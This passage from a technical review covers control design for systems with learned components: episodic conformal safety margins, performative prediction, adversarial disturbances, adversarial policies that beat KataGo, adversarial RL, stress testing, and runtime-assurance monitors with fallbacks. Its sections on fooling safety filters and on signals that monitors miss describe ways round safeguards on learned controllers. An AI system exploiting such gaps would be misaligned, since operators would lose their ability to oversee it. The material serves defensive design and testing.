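The example is artificial, and a designer who plotted the calibration runs would see x rising where the model predicted a fall. The conformal score does not show this because it measures only the size of the error. Milder versions are more plausible, such as a model whose error grows with the strength of braking.

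### Updating the margin in episodes

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues break this circular dependence by keeping the margin fixed for an episode of many runs, then choosing the next margin to cover the error under the next controller. This requires a limit, which they call a shift budget, on how much a change of controller can raise the error.

Suppose two controllers start from the same state, and their inputs differ by at most D at any state in the operating region. The different inputs lead to different states, and the gap between the two trajectories can grow during the run. If the dynamics, the model and the controllers all change at limited rates from state to state, the largest errors in the two runs differ by at most βD, where β depends on those rates and on the length of the run. If changing the margin by one unit changes the input by at most L at any state, then it changes the largest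 error by at most κ = βL.

Let q be the calibrated bound from runs under the current margin r₀. The next margin r must satisfy

r ≥ q + κ|r − r₀|.

For κ below 1, the smallest solution is

r = (q − κr₀)/(1 − κ) if q ≥ r₀, and r = (q + κr₀)/(1 + κ) if q < r₀.

The proof uses adversarially robust conformal prediction, which raises an ordinary conformal bound by the most an adversary could add to a score. Here, the change of controller, rather than an adversary, alters the scores.

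Suppose the drone's largest error per flight is 0.3 without a margin and grows by 0.2 for each unit of margin, because the filter brakes harder. A designer who calibrates once, on flights without a margin, sets r = 0.3, and the largest error rises to 0.36. Repeatedly setting the margin to the last measured error gives 0.36, then 0.372, and so on, each slightly smaller than the error it produces. With κ = 0.2, the update rule gives 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 in one step, which equals the error under that margin.

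The rule initially sets too large a margin if increasing the margin reduces the error. If each unit of margin lowered the error by 0.2, a margin of 0.25 would be enough, but the rule would still set it to 0.375 first and reach 0.25 one episode later. With γ = 0.5, the drone would fly 0.25 units further below its ceiling than necessary during that episode.

The method also needs more runs than ordinary split conformal prediction, because its guarantee applies to the particular calibration set and not just to the average over possible sets. With probability at least 1 − δ, the designer obtains a margin that the next controller's runs exceed with probability at most α. To achieve this, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calibrate for a miss rate of

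α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With α = 10 per cent, δ = 5 per cent and n = 200 runs, this is 1.3 per cent, so q is the third-largest of the 200 scores. The formula requires at least 150 runs for a miss rate of 10 per cent and 600 for 5 per cent, compared with 9 and 19 for the ordinary method.

### What the guarantee assumes

Every episode must draw its starting states from the same distribution, and those states must be the only source of randomness. The theory therefore does not cover a random gust in mid-flight or another pilot who reacts to the new controller. The filter must always find a permitted input, and the system must stay in a known region for every margin being considered. The designer also needs bounds on how quickly the true dynamics change within that region, even though those dynamics are unknown.

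The value the formula gives for β grows exponentially with the length of the run. In the pendulum study described below, gravity changes the angular acceleration by up to 14.7 units per radian, so the exponential factor exceeds 10³¹ over five seconds. The study uses κ = 0.8, which must therefore be an estimate or a choice, not the worst-case value. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow the designer to estimate β from data, although this reduces confidence somewhat. The real sensitivity can be far below the formula's value because a stabilising controller pulls nearby trajectories together, but an estimate that is too low makes the margin too small.

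The margins are proven to converge only if κ is below 1/3. For κ below 1, at most one margin, the ideal one, equals the error quantile that it produces. Apart from sampling error, each episode multiplies the margin's distance from this ideal by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), which is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3. At κ = 0.3 the factor is 6/7, and a persistent sampling error of size C can leave the margin up to 10C from the ideal. For κ between 1/3 and 1, each episode still has its coverage guarantee.

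In the reversed-input example, κ is at least 2, so the method cannot repair that controller. The designer would have to correct the model.

### Three simulated case studies

In the first case study, the controller must keep a pendulum upright. Instead of a barrier function, it uses a control Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that the controller must keep decreasing. In the second, a point moves through a maze of 17 round obstacles, each surrounded by a field that turns the commanded motion by up to 32 degrees. Both use 200 calibration runs per episode and aim for 90 per cent coverage, the share of runs whose error stays within the margin. The table gives the results of the last episode.

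| Task and method | Margin | Coverage | Stable or safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, no margin | 0 | 0% | 36% |
| Pendulum, calibrated once | 0.5271 | 98% | 100% |
| Pendulum, recalibrated without a budget | 0.5272 | 99% | 100% |
| Pendulum, recalibrated with a budget | 0.5282 | 100% | 100% |
| Maze, no margin | 0 | not given | 26.2% |
| Maze, calibrated once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Maze, recalibrated without a budget | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
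| Maze, recalibrated with a budget | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

A single calibration was enough on the pendulum. In the maze, it fell far short of the coverage target but caused no collisions. The filter reserves space for an error that points straight at the obstacle, but most of the maze's errors turn the motion sideways, so a run can exceed its margin and remain safe. The maze results therefore confirm that coverage can fail after one calibration, but only the constructed example shows a loss of safety.

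The maze, with a κ of 0.3, is also the only case study that meets the convergence condition. Its margin settled within about two episodes. The pendulum's margin settled too, although its κ of 0.8 is far outside the range that the proof covers.

The third case study is a simulated quadcopter that flies between columns towards a goal, with κ = 0.6. A large margin made it stop and start in front of the gaps, and these abrupt speed changes increased the model's error. The first flights used a margin of 2 and gave a calibrated bound of 0.671. Quadcopters that kept 0.671 as a permanent margin got stuck. Repeated updates lowered the margin until the quadcopters could pass safely. Calibrating only once made the controller too cautious, because the hedge had caused part of the error it was meant to cover. The simulator also adds random noise to the thrust, which the theory does not cover.

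### Why one controller's data fit several models

A designer may be unable to predict how a new controller will behave, even with a large log of data from an old one. Suppose the designer in the running example does not know the coefficients in x(k+1) = a x(k) + b u(k) + w(k) and fits them to flights under u = −0.618x. The input in those flights is always the same multiple of the height, so the data determine only a − 0.618b = 0.382. The true values a = b = 1 fit, but so do a = 1.618 and b = 2, or a = 0.382 and b = 0. All three models give the same predictions for the old flights, but for a new gain of 1 they give closed-loop poles of 0, −0.382 and 0.382, respectively. Adding small random inputs during data collection would let the designer tell the models apart.

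*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) describes this problem for neural networks. Engineers often cannot collect data from an unstable machine without a baseline controller, and that controller's inputs respond to the same disturbances that affect the state. The network may then learn the effect of the disturbances as part of the dynamics, which Lippi calls the identification error. When the trained network starts to act, it moves the system away from the recorded states and adds an action error.

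Lippi estimates how far a small error in the network's parameters shifts the state by passing the resulting input error through the stabilised loop. On the drone with the LQG gain, a constant input error of 0.1 moves the height by 0.1/0.618 = 0.16 units and adds 0.026 to the cost per step. The estimate is local, so it can't predict what happens far from the original operating point.

Lippi recommends keeping the baseline controller in the loop and letting the network continue to learn slowly. The proof requires a learning rate below 2 divided by the maximum curvature of the loss, but engineers cannot compute that curvature while the machine is running. In a simulated nonlinear oscillator, Lippi instead capped the size of each update. This reduced the divergence seen with a fixed network, but the cap is a heuristic without a guarantee.

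### Other ways to allow for the controller's influence

A designer can also keep the system near the old data instead of following it to new states. Dean and colleagues' design does this by keeping SΦ, the product of the error's slope and the loop's sensitivity to the error, below 1. Like κ < 1, this condition means that any increase in the error must cause a smaller further increase. Staying near the data avoids repeated calibration, but it also rules out better controllers that would take the system elsewhere.

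Another option is to estimate a new policy's risk from old records before using it. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) does this for a policy that keeps learning from data it collects. In each round, the method estimates the risk of every policy on a finite list of candidates, such as more and less cautious versions of the same policy. Each estimate gives more weight to past records that the candidate would have been likely to produce. The method then adds an allowance for the largest underestimate across all candidates. Only candidates whose total stays within the risk limit may run. If none qualifies, a fallback policy with a known, acceptable risk runs instead.

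As the number of rounds grows, the probability of choosing a policy that is too risky falls to at most a chosen δ, but there is no guarantee for any finite number of rounds. The method needs to know the probability with which each policy chose each action, and every action must have some minimum probability. It also assumes that each new situation is independent of earlier actions. That assumption suits the tests, which include cancer diagnosis and question answering, but it fails for a drone, because the drone's next height depends on its last input.

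Reweighting whole flights would rarely solve this. Suppose w has variance 1, the old controller uses the LQG gain and adds random inputs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the new controller uses a gain of 0.758 and adds random inputs of the same size. The KL divergence between the two controllers is then more than 1 per step, or over 100 for a flight of 100 steps, so hardly any recorded flight would resemble one under the new gain.

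Fochesato and colleagues put the controller's influence into the ambiguity set. Like Petersen's budget for a whole run, their limit on the KL divergence at each step grows with the state and the input:

ρ + ½‖E₁x + E₂u‖².

For the drone, E₂ = 0.2/σ would allow the mean error to grow by 0.2 per unit of input. The optimiser then accounts for the uncertainty that a large correction adds, as well as the effort it takes. But the controller now changes which distributions the opponent may choose, so the convergence proof for fixed sets no longer applies. Fochesato and colleagues use an approximate scheme that replaces one nonlinear term with a linear estimate. The designer must supply ρ, E₁ and E₂, and can learn the last two only from data that cover the relevant states and inputs.

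Fabiani's robust-performance bound on generalisation limits the gap between the average loss on the training data and the expected loss. It applies to independent examples from one fixed distribution, so it does not cover data from a new controller. The bound can still help with retraining, because if replacing one of N examples changes the component's output by at most c/N, replacing a fifth of them changes it by at most c/5. This limits how much one update can change the controller.

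| Approach | Guarantee | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic margins, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | Coverage for the next controller, with chosen confidence | κ, the operating region, an unchanged distribution of starting states |
| Staying near the data | Bounds on error and deviation if SΦ < 1 | The slope S and the dynamics |
| Online risk control, Guo and colleagues | Risk limit as the number of rounds grows | Action probabilities and a safe fallback |
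| Decision-dependent sets, Fochesato and colleagues | Approximate protection against the assumed set | How the error grows with state and input |
| Robust generalisation, Fabiani | Limit on expected loss under the training distribution | The effect of one example and the loop's gain |
| Slow online learning, Lippi | Local convergence if the learning rate is low enough | A stabilising baseline and the curvature of the loss |

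Although κ is its weak point, the episodic method fits best for a physical machine whose controller will change several times, because it covers the next controller before that controller runs.

### Releasing a changed controller

The same reasoning applies to any change of controller, including a new gain or a retrained policy. If flights under the current controller give a bound q and the filter reserves a margin r, the spare margin is r − q. The new controller's inputs may then differ from the old ones by at most

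D = (r − q)/β.

Suppose the drone has r = 0.8, q = 0.5 and β = 1.5, so that D = 0.2. If it operates within 2 units of its target, the gain may change by at most 0.1 per release. Moving from the LQG gain of 0.618 to the H-infinity gain of 1 then takes at least four releases.

To estimate β, the designer can simulate pairs of flights from the same starting state, one under each controller, and divide the difference in their largest errors by the largest difference in input. The pairs are only a sample, so β should be larger than the highest ratio among them. The simulator has to reproduce the learned component's errors, or the ratio will be meaningless.

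After each release, the designer collects new runs and recomputes q from them alone, because earlier runs come from a different controller. For an overall confidence of 95 per cent across four releases, δ can be 1.25 per cent for each. At a miss rate of 10 per cent, this requires at least 220 runs per release. If q stays at 0.5, the next step can be as large as the last. If q rises to 0.65, the spare margin halves and so does the next step. If q reaches 0.8, the designer should restore the previous controller and find out where the large errors occurred.

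The budget from the previous release also covers the flights that collect the new data. No earlier budget covers the first flights, so the first controller needs a simulator, a tether or plenty of empty space.

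## Errors chosen by adversaries or by people who adapt

Recalibrating the margin after each release works only if nobody else reacts to the new controller. Attackers react by choosing errors that make the control loop fail. Drivers and electricity users react to get a shorter journey or a smaller bill, and change the errors as a side effect. In both cases the errors depend on people's choices, so a design that treats them as noise can fail.

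### Why past size does not predict future direction

An LQG designer summarises the logged errors by their average size and treats their signs as random. Errors of the same average size can cancel out or add up, as with the three drone models that had equal mean squared errors. An attacker can choose the signs so that the errors always add up.

The log also contains the past signs, but they help predict future signs only if the attacker keeps to the same pattern. An attacker who knows that the controller relies on the pattern has a reason to break it.

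### The assumptions in turn

**Independence over time.** Suppose an attacker tosses a coin before each flight of the drone in the running example, then pushes the drone by +1 at every step if the coin lands heads and by −1 at every step if it lands tails. The error averages to zero over many flights but is constant within each one, which raises the LQG controller's cost from 1.6 to 3.6 per step.

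An attacker can also push the drone the same way on every flight, so that the errors don't average to zero. A controller that estimates a constant error and cancels it works well at first. But if the attacker reverses the push once the estimate has settled at 1, the drone has an uncancelled error of size 2 until the estimate catches up.

An attacker who sees a drone's height can always push it away from its target. If each push is at most 1 at any height, this does no more harm than a constant push of 1, which also keeps the drone on one side of the target. The danger is greater when the attacker can exploit a learned model whose errors grow in unfamiliar states, because an error proportional to the height can destabilise the control loop.

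A conformal bound assumes that errors in calibration and in use come from the same distribution. An attacker can break this assumption by waiting to attack until the designer has collected the calibration data. A bound of 0.5 computed from 99 flights without an attack then guarantees nothing about the hundredth. The designer needs a bound based on what the attacker can do, such as how far a false signal can move one sensor's reading before a second sensor contradicts it.

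A KL ball contains only distributions that reweight errors the nominal distribution allows. If the nominal distribution is the empirical distribution of logged errors and the largest of these is 0.8, any distribution that gives an error of 0.9 positive probability has infinite divergence, however small that probability is. A Wasserstein ball can include such errors because moving probability outside the logged range adds only a finite distance. For example, moving 1 per cent of the probability by 5 units gives a 2-Wasserstein distance of √(0.01 × 25) = 0.5.

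| Broken assumption | Hedges that can still cover the error | Hedges that cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Independence over time | Sets over the whole run, H-infinity | Sets of independent errors |
| Zero mean | H-infinity, L1, tubes | A larger assumed variance |
| No dependence on the state | Small-gain condition, budgets that grow with the state | Fixed sets of independent, zero-mean noise |
| Fixed distribution | Limits on what the attacker can do | Conformal bounds, trust based on past accuracy |
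| No errors outside the nominal range | Wasserstein balls, sufficiently wide error limits | KL balls and CVaR around the log |

### An adversary who sees the noise

Most attacks come on top of ordinary noise, and an attacker who can observe the noise can reinforce it. In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, the adversary knows the state and the current random error before adding its own, and only the average square of what it adds is limited. With a penalty on this added error δ in place of the limit, its worst choice has the form

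δ = E x + D w,

where E and D are constants that depend on the system and the penalty.

Suppose the drone's random error has variance 1 and the added error has a mean square of at most 1. At a gain of 0.758, the worst added error is 0.21x + 0.89w, so the adversary nearly doubles every random error w. The table compares the effect of this worst added error on the average cost with the effects of two simpler additions of the same mean square.

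| Gain K | Independent noise added | Constant push added | Adversary who sees the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.618 (LQG) | 3.24 | 5.24 | 7.58 |
| 0.758 (risk-sensitive) | 3.35 | 4.41 | 7.11 |
| 1 (H-infinity) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |

The H-infinity gain is the best of the three against a constant push but the worst against the adversary who sees the noise. That adversary does much of its damage by enlarging the noise, and a high gain performs poorly when the noise is large. The H-infinity gain becomes the best only when the added error's mean square exceeds about 11 times the noise variance.

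The same paper shows that, under random noise alone, robustness increases the control cost by an amount at most proportional to σ²/(γ⁴ν), where σ² is the noise variance, γ is the guaranteed H-infinity level, and ν measures how well the inputs can move the state in its hardest direction. Systems that are easy to steer in every direction therefore lose little performance. In the paper's simulations with incomplete measurements, poor steering and poor sensing together worsened the trade-off between robustness and performance.

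### People with aims of their own

Worst-case design treats the controller and the adversary as players in a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. A leader-follower game better describes drivers and electricity users, who gain nothing from the controller's losses as such. In this game, the designer first commits to a controller, and the drivers or users then respond in whatever way suits them.

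The drone's equation can also describe an automated car in traffic. Let x be how far the gap to the car ahead falls short of its target, and u the correction the car makes by dropping back. The error w is random variation with variance 1 plus a steady push b from drivers who cut in. With u = −Kx, this push leaves an average shortfall of b/K. If drivers keep cutting in until they have taken one unit of the gap, b settles at K, so they push harder against a car that drops back more readily.

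A designer who starts with the LQG gain of 0.618 observes a push of 0.618 and an average cost of 3.00. The best gain against that push is 0.855, with a predicted cost of 2.67. But drivers respond to the new gain, so the actual cost is 3.50. Further redesigns give gains of 0.949 and 0.983, approaching 1, where the cost is 4.00. Redesigning no longer changes the controller there, because a gain of 1 is the best gain against the push it causes.

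*Performative Prediction* calls such a point performatively stable. A performatively optimal controller has the lowest cost once everyone has responded to it. For the car, the optimal gain is 0.49, which is below the LQG gain and has a cost of 2.92. Redesign and the H-infinity hedge both lead to a gain of 1, so hedging against these drivers as if they were adversaries raises the cost by 1.00 per step.

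*Performative Prediction* proves that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if

ε β/γ < 1.

Here ε limits how far the data distribution moves, in Wasserstein distance, per unit change in the model's parameters. β limits how quickly the loss function's gradient changes, and γ is the function's minimum curvature in any direction. Each retraining multiplies the distance between two candidate models by at most εβ/γ. If any one of the conditions on ε, β and γ is dropped, retraining never converges in some examples.

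Repeated redesign can converge quickly to a poor controller. It does so for the car, where each redesign near the stable point cuts the remaining distance by about two thirds. Under further conditions the stable and optimal points lie close together, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable solution can be far from optimal. They identify conditions under which the loss after people respond is convex, so a designer can minimise it directly. To do this, the car's designer would have to try at least two gains and record the push at each, since data from one gain do not show how drivers respond to another.

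### Thresholds and mixtures

When people respond abruptly to a forecast, there may be no stable point. Suppose an electricity controller sets a high price whenever it forecasts evening demand above half of capacity, and a low price otherwise. Users move all their flexible demand to another hour when the price is high and move it back when the price is low. If demand is 0 after a forecast of 1, and 1 after a forecast of 0, a forecaster that retrains on the previous evening's demand will alternate between the two forecasts forever.

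Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that random mixtures of models avoid this problem no matter how people respond. The mixture comes from a no-regret algorithm, whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. For the electricity controller, an equal mixture of the forecasts 0.50 and 0.51 is almost stable, because no fixed forecast would reduce the average squared error by more than about 0.005. The mixture removes the reason to retrain, but it does not steady the grid, because demand still jumps between 0 and 1.

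The guarantee is weaker when people's responses also change how the state evolves. Mandal (2026) shows in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* that mixtures of policies still reach local stability, in which no small change of policy would help. They may fall short of global stability, in which no other policy would do better in the environments that the mixture creates. The size of this gap depends on how much a change of policy can alter the transitions between states, and no algorithm can eliminate it using only feedback from observed runs. The theory also assumes that people respond to the policy drawn for each run, but drivers who know a fleet only by reputation would respond to the whole mixture.

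A separate line of work aims directly at the optimum, among them *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

### Performative control of linear systems

Cai, Han and Cao (2024), in *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, extend the theory to a linear system whose matrix A varies randomly from step to step, with a distribution that depends on the controller. Each step t has its own sensitivity ε_t, which limits how far that distribution moves when the controller changes. Redesign converges to a unique stable controller if

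Σ ε_t N_t < m,

where m is the curvature of the total cost and N_t adds up the effects of a change at step t on all later steps. Responses early in a run therefore matter most.

If the system stays stable whatever people do, a small sum of sensitivities is enough. If deviations always grow, early sensitivities have to be exponentially smaller than late ones. With growth of 10 per cent per step over 60 steps, the limit on the first sensitivity is about 3,000 times tighter than on the last.

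Cai and colleagues simulated an investor who trades ten stocks over 60 days and whose trades influence the market. They used the same set of sensitivities in rising, falling and random order. Redesign converged for all three orders in the stable case, but in the unstable case it diverged for the falling and random orders. They conclude that no stable controller exists for those two orders in the unstable case, but their condition is only sufficient, so one might still exist.

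They mention automated cars as motivation but do not test the theory on traffic. In their model, the controller can influence A but not w, so the model leaves out the steady push in the car example.

### What opponents of Go programs found

Go provides some of the clearest evidence on errors chosen by adversaries, because a learned program can be far stronger than any human on average and still misjudge certain positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and training them took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. Although these opponents lost to amateurs, they beat KataGo by leading it into positions that it misjudged and that had rarely come up in ordinary games.

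Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was the work of KataGo's developer, who had already added hand-written examples of the losing positions to its training. For the second, the researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they built a program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The table gives the attackers' win rates at two settings for how much the program searches before each move.

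| Defence | Wins at 512 search visits | Wins at 65,536 search visits |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions | 91% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 42% |
| Different network | not given | 78% |

The results in the two columns come from different attackers and, in the first row, also from successive versions of KataGo. The attackers in the first column needed no more than about 6 per cent of the computation used for the program they beat. More search often helped the defender. For example, the attacker that won 81 per cent of games when the defender used 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits.

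Each defence did well against the attack it had trained on. Defending against a fixed attack also took comparatively little computation, since finding attacks took 18 times as much as training the defender in the nine-round experiment. The defences failed because a new attacker could adapt to them. Testing a control system against past attacks is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle future ones. The comparison with control systems is limited because these attackers could query the program's network as often as they liked, while someone attacking a physical machine will usually get fewer attempts.

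Defences for robots also give partial protection. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, transferred robustness learned on some manipulation tasks to policies for others, without collecting attack data for the new tasks. In trials on a physical robot arm with printed patterns meant to mislead the policy, the average success rate rose from 20.3 to 45.8 per cent.

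### Training a controller against an adversary

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning applies the same idea to continuous control by training one learner to control the system while another supplies the disturbances. Training the drone on independent random noise produces the LQG gain whatever the noise variance, but training it against an adversary that can push in a consistent direction produces a higher gain. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* uses the equivalence between the game these learners play and the risk-sensitive cost to find the best policy for that cost.

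Adversarial training can itself make the loop unstable. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, show this for a system with a single state. The controller's initial gain is stable, with a closed-loop pole of 0.63. When the adversary improves its policy against this fixed gain, its payoff has no maximum and it pushes the pole past 1, even though the game has an equilibrium in which the loop is stable.

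The drone can fail in the same way. Suppose the adversary incurs a penalty of 3w² for an error w. The equilibrium gain is then 0.82. If training starts from the LQG gain, however, a constant error adds 3.6w² to the controller's cost, which exceeds the penalty, so the adversary always benefits from a larger error. Training has to start from a gain above 0.71, where a constant error adds less than 3w².

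A robust starting gain is not always enough. In a second example on the same system, the controller and the adversary take turns fully optimising against each other. The adversary first chooses an error proportional to the state. The training objective is the controller's cost minus the adversary's penalty, which is 13.6x² per step. Near the edge of instability, the controller's own cost is only about 9.6x² per step, so the controller lowers the objective by letting the state grow.

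To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues let the adversary optimise fully but allow the controller only one small step each time. They prove that, if the initial controller is robust, every later one is too and the process converges to the equilibrium. For harder systems, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) warn in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that a strong adversary is often easier to learn than a stable controller. An adversary that is too strong can leave the final policy less robust.

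### Attacks that the worst-case design leaves out

A worst-case guarantee covers a particular set of errors, and an attacker can look for one outside it. Slightly exceeding the guarantee's limit is most dangerous when the limit is on the error's slope. For example, at a gain of 0.758, an error of 0.75x leaves the loop barely stable and an error of 0.77x makes it unstable.

An attacker can also use a channel the designer did not prepare for. Suppose the drone's designer has prepared for pushes w, but the attacker falsifies the height reading by e. With the LQG gain, any sensor error with a mean square of 1 causes a loss of exactly 1 per step, whether it is constant, random or alternating. With the H-infinity gain, a reading that is alternately 1 too high and 1 too low causes a loss of 5 per step, so the hedge against pushes has made this attack five times as harmful.

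*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* gives equations for a design that covers an adversary disturbing both the dynamics and the measurement. Unlike in LQG control, the filter then depends on the feedback design. The designer still has to specify how strongly the adversary can disturb each one.

An attacker can also target the safety filter. A separate sensor protects the filter from faults in the controller's sensor, but gives an attacker a second sensor to corrupt. Suppose the filter's sensor reads 6 units too high while the drone hovers at its target, 4 units below the ceiling and 2 above the ground. With γ = 0.5 and r = 0.3, the filter allows only u ≤ −1.3 − 0.5x, and it overrides the controller even though the controller has the correct height. The drone descends to −1.3, then to −1.95, and hits the ground on the third step. A designer who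 adds the filter for the ceiling therefore also needs a constraint for the ground, based on a sensor that the same attack cannot reach.

### Searching for failures

Search-based stress testing looks for such cases in simulation before an attacker or bad luck finds them. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, presents and applies to an aircraft collision-avoidance system, uses reinforcement learning to choose the disturbances. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

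maximise the probability of the run, subject to the run ending in failure.

For Gaussian errors, the most probable failure is the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. Under the LQG gain, the most probable way for the drone to hit its ceiling is a series of growing pushes that ends with 0.5, 1.3 and 3.4, with a sum of squares of 13.7. Under the H-infinity gain, it is a single push of 4, with a sum of squares of 16. The series that makes the LQG drone hit its ceiling takes the H-infinity drone only to 3.4. An extension of Lee's method searches for runs like this, in which one system fails and another does not, so a designer can use it to compare a controller with and without its hedge.

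The probabilities come from the simulator's noise model, which an attacker has no reason to follow. To find attacks, a designer should rank runs by how much effort each would take an attacker, and let the search alter every signal the attacker could reach.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the original adaptive stress testing method tends to find unavoidable failures and to rediscover the same types. Adding knowledge about driving to the search produced a larger and more varied set of failures. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more probable than those found by a tree search.

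A search for failures that finds none is harder to interpret than a series of random tests that all pass. If 3,000 random runs pass, the failure rate under the simulated conditions is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The search gives no such bound, because its runs are not a random sample. It shows only that one algorithm, with a certain amount of computation and control over certain signals, found no failure in one simulator.

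With moderate search, the nine-round Go program usually beat every attacker it had trained against, but a new attacker beat it in most games after about 500 GPU-days of training. Much less training might not have produced a reliable attack. For a linear loop with a known model, the designer can calculate the worst case over all disturbances of a given energy, without searching for attacks. That calculation is rarely possible for a learned policy, so the test report should state the search algorithm, its budget and the signals it could change.

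## Monitors and fallback controllers

A learned component may meet conditions that its stress tests did not cover, so many designers add a monitor, a test that runs during operation and signals when the component or its inputs no longer fit the design model. A switch then hands control to a fallback, a simpler controller that does not need the component. The switch removes the component's influence at once, whereas a trust parameter shifts it gradually.

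In the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues described in 1998, the learned component provides performance in ordinary conditions, while safety depends on the monitor, the switch and the fallback controller. Engineers can verify those three parts by conventional means if they are simple enough.

### Runtime assurance in aviation

To certify aircraft software, engineers normally show that the code does what its requirements specify and nothing else. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, points out that engineers cannot trace anything in a neural network's code to a requirement. Runtime assurance, the aviation version of Simplex, leaves the network unverified and limits what it can do to the aircraft.

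The standards organisation ASTM has published a practice for this, F3269, in two editions. The 2017 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior*, covered unmanned aircraft. The 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, may also apply to aspects of crewed aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, writing from inside the working group, explain the design in *ASTM F3269*. Besides the monitor, switch and fallback, the design has an input manager that checks unverified data before the other parts use them. All these parts need the assurance level that the learned function would otherwise have needed.

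The practice also requires the designer to provide, at every point where the learned function may operate, a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing for some speed or sensor range, the designer has to add it or forbid operation there. In return, the manufacturer can upgrade the learned function after certification with fewer changes to the approval.

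F3269 does not bind regulators, but ASTM expects it to provide a way to accept functions that are hard to certify by traditional methods. In 2020, Cofer described the goal as a standard good enough for the US regulator, the FAA, to let unmanned aircraft change their learned functions without recertification. FAA staff helped to write the second edition, and one contributed an example in which a conventional controller backs up a learning autopilot and the pilot backs up both. But Nagarajan and colleagues noted at the time that civil aviation authorities still required traditional certification. In Europe, the regulator EASA has a "specific" category for drones, with requirements that depend on the risk of each mission. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that a monitor can lower that risk, for instance by ending the flight of a drone that has left its permitted area before it reaches a town.

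The approach helps only if the monitor and fallback are easier to verify than the learned component, and Cofer lists this as an open problem. A geofence monitor needs only a position and a map, but a monitor that judges whether a camera image shows a clear runway may need another neural network.

### What a monitor can watch

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Images unlike the training data | Changes that a single image does not show, such as a heavier load |
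| Internal features | Patterns that accompany failures | Failures that barely alter the features |
| Outputs | Erratic or inconsistent commands | Smooth, consistent commands that are wrong |
| Agreement between sensors | A fault in one sensor | A fault that affects both in the same way |
| Prediction residuals | Errors in the learned dynamics | Small biases, for a while, and constant errors in the sensor |
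| Distance to a constraint | Danger from any cause | Errors that have not yet moved the system |

Input monitors often react to novelty that does no harm. In *Progress Probes $P^2$*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) compared monitors for a robot policy that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. They rated each monitor by the probability that a failed run gets a higher alarm score than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Two input monitors scored 0.87 and 0.88 on tasks they had trained on, but about 0.66 on new ones. A monitor of the policy's internal features scored 0.91 on the training tasks and 0.90 on the new ones.

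How well an output monitor works depends on how the policy behaves when it fails, so *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two detectors. One works well when an unfamiliar scene makes the robot jerk, and the other works well when the robot keeps repeating an action or falls back on a default movement. Only the combination was reliable across tasks.

A monitor that measures the distance to a constraint is the easiest kind to verify because it doesn't have to identify the cause of an error. However, it can signal a problem only after the error has moved the system.

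### How long detection takes

For the drone in the running example, the residual is w(k) = x(k+1) − x(k) − u(k). Suppose that w is normally white noise with variance 1 and a new wind adds a constant bias b. A single large residual proves little, so the cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + b w(k) − b²/2)

The added term is the logarithm of how much more probable w(k) is with the bias than without it. It averages −b²/2 in normal flight, which keeps S near zero, and +b²/2 once the bias is present. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds ln N, so false alarms are at least N steps apart on average.

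The average growth under the bias, b²/2, is the KL divergence between the two distributions. The delay is therefore about

ln N / KL = 2 ln N / b².

For N = 100,000, ln N is 11.5. The table also gives the average height error at which the drone settles if nothing intervenes.

| Bias | Delay in steps | Height error, LQG gain | Height error, H-infinity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92 | 0.81 | 0.5 |
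| 1 | 23 | 1.62 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.24 | 2 |

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, for large N, no test with the same false-alarm rate has a substantially shorter worst-case delay. The formula assumes that the designer tuned the test to the actual bias. A test tuned to a bias of 1 takes about 4,500 steps to detect a bias of 0.25, compared with roughly 370 for a test tuned to 0.25. Designers who don't know the bias can run several tests side by side, but they must then accept more false alarms or raise the thresholds.

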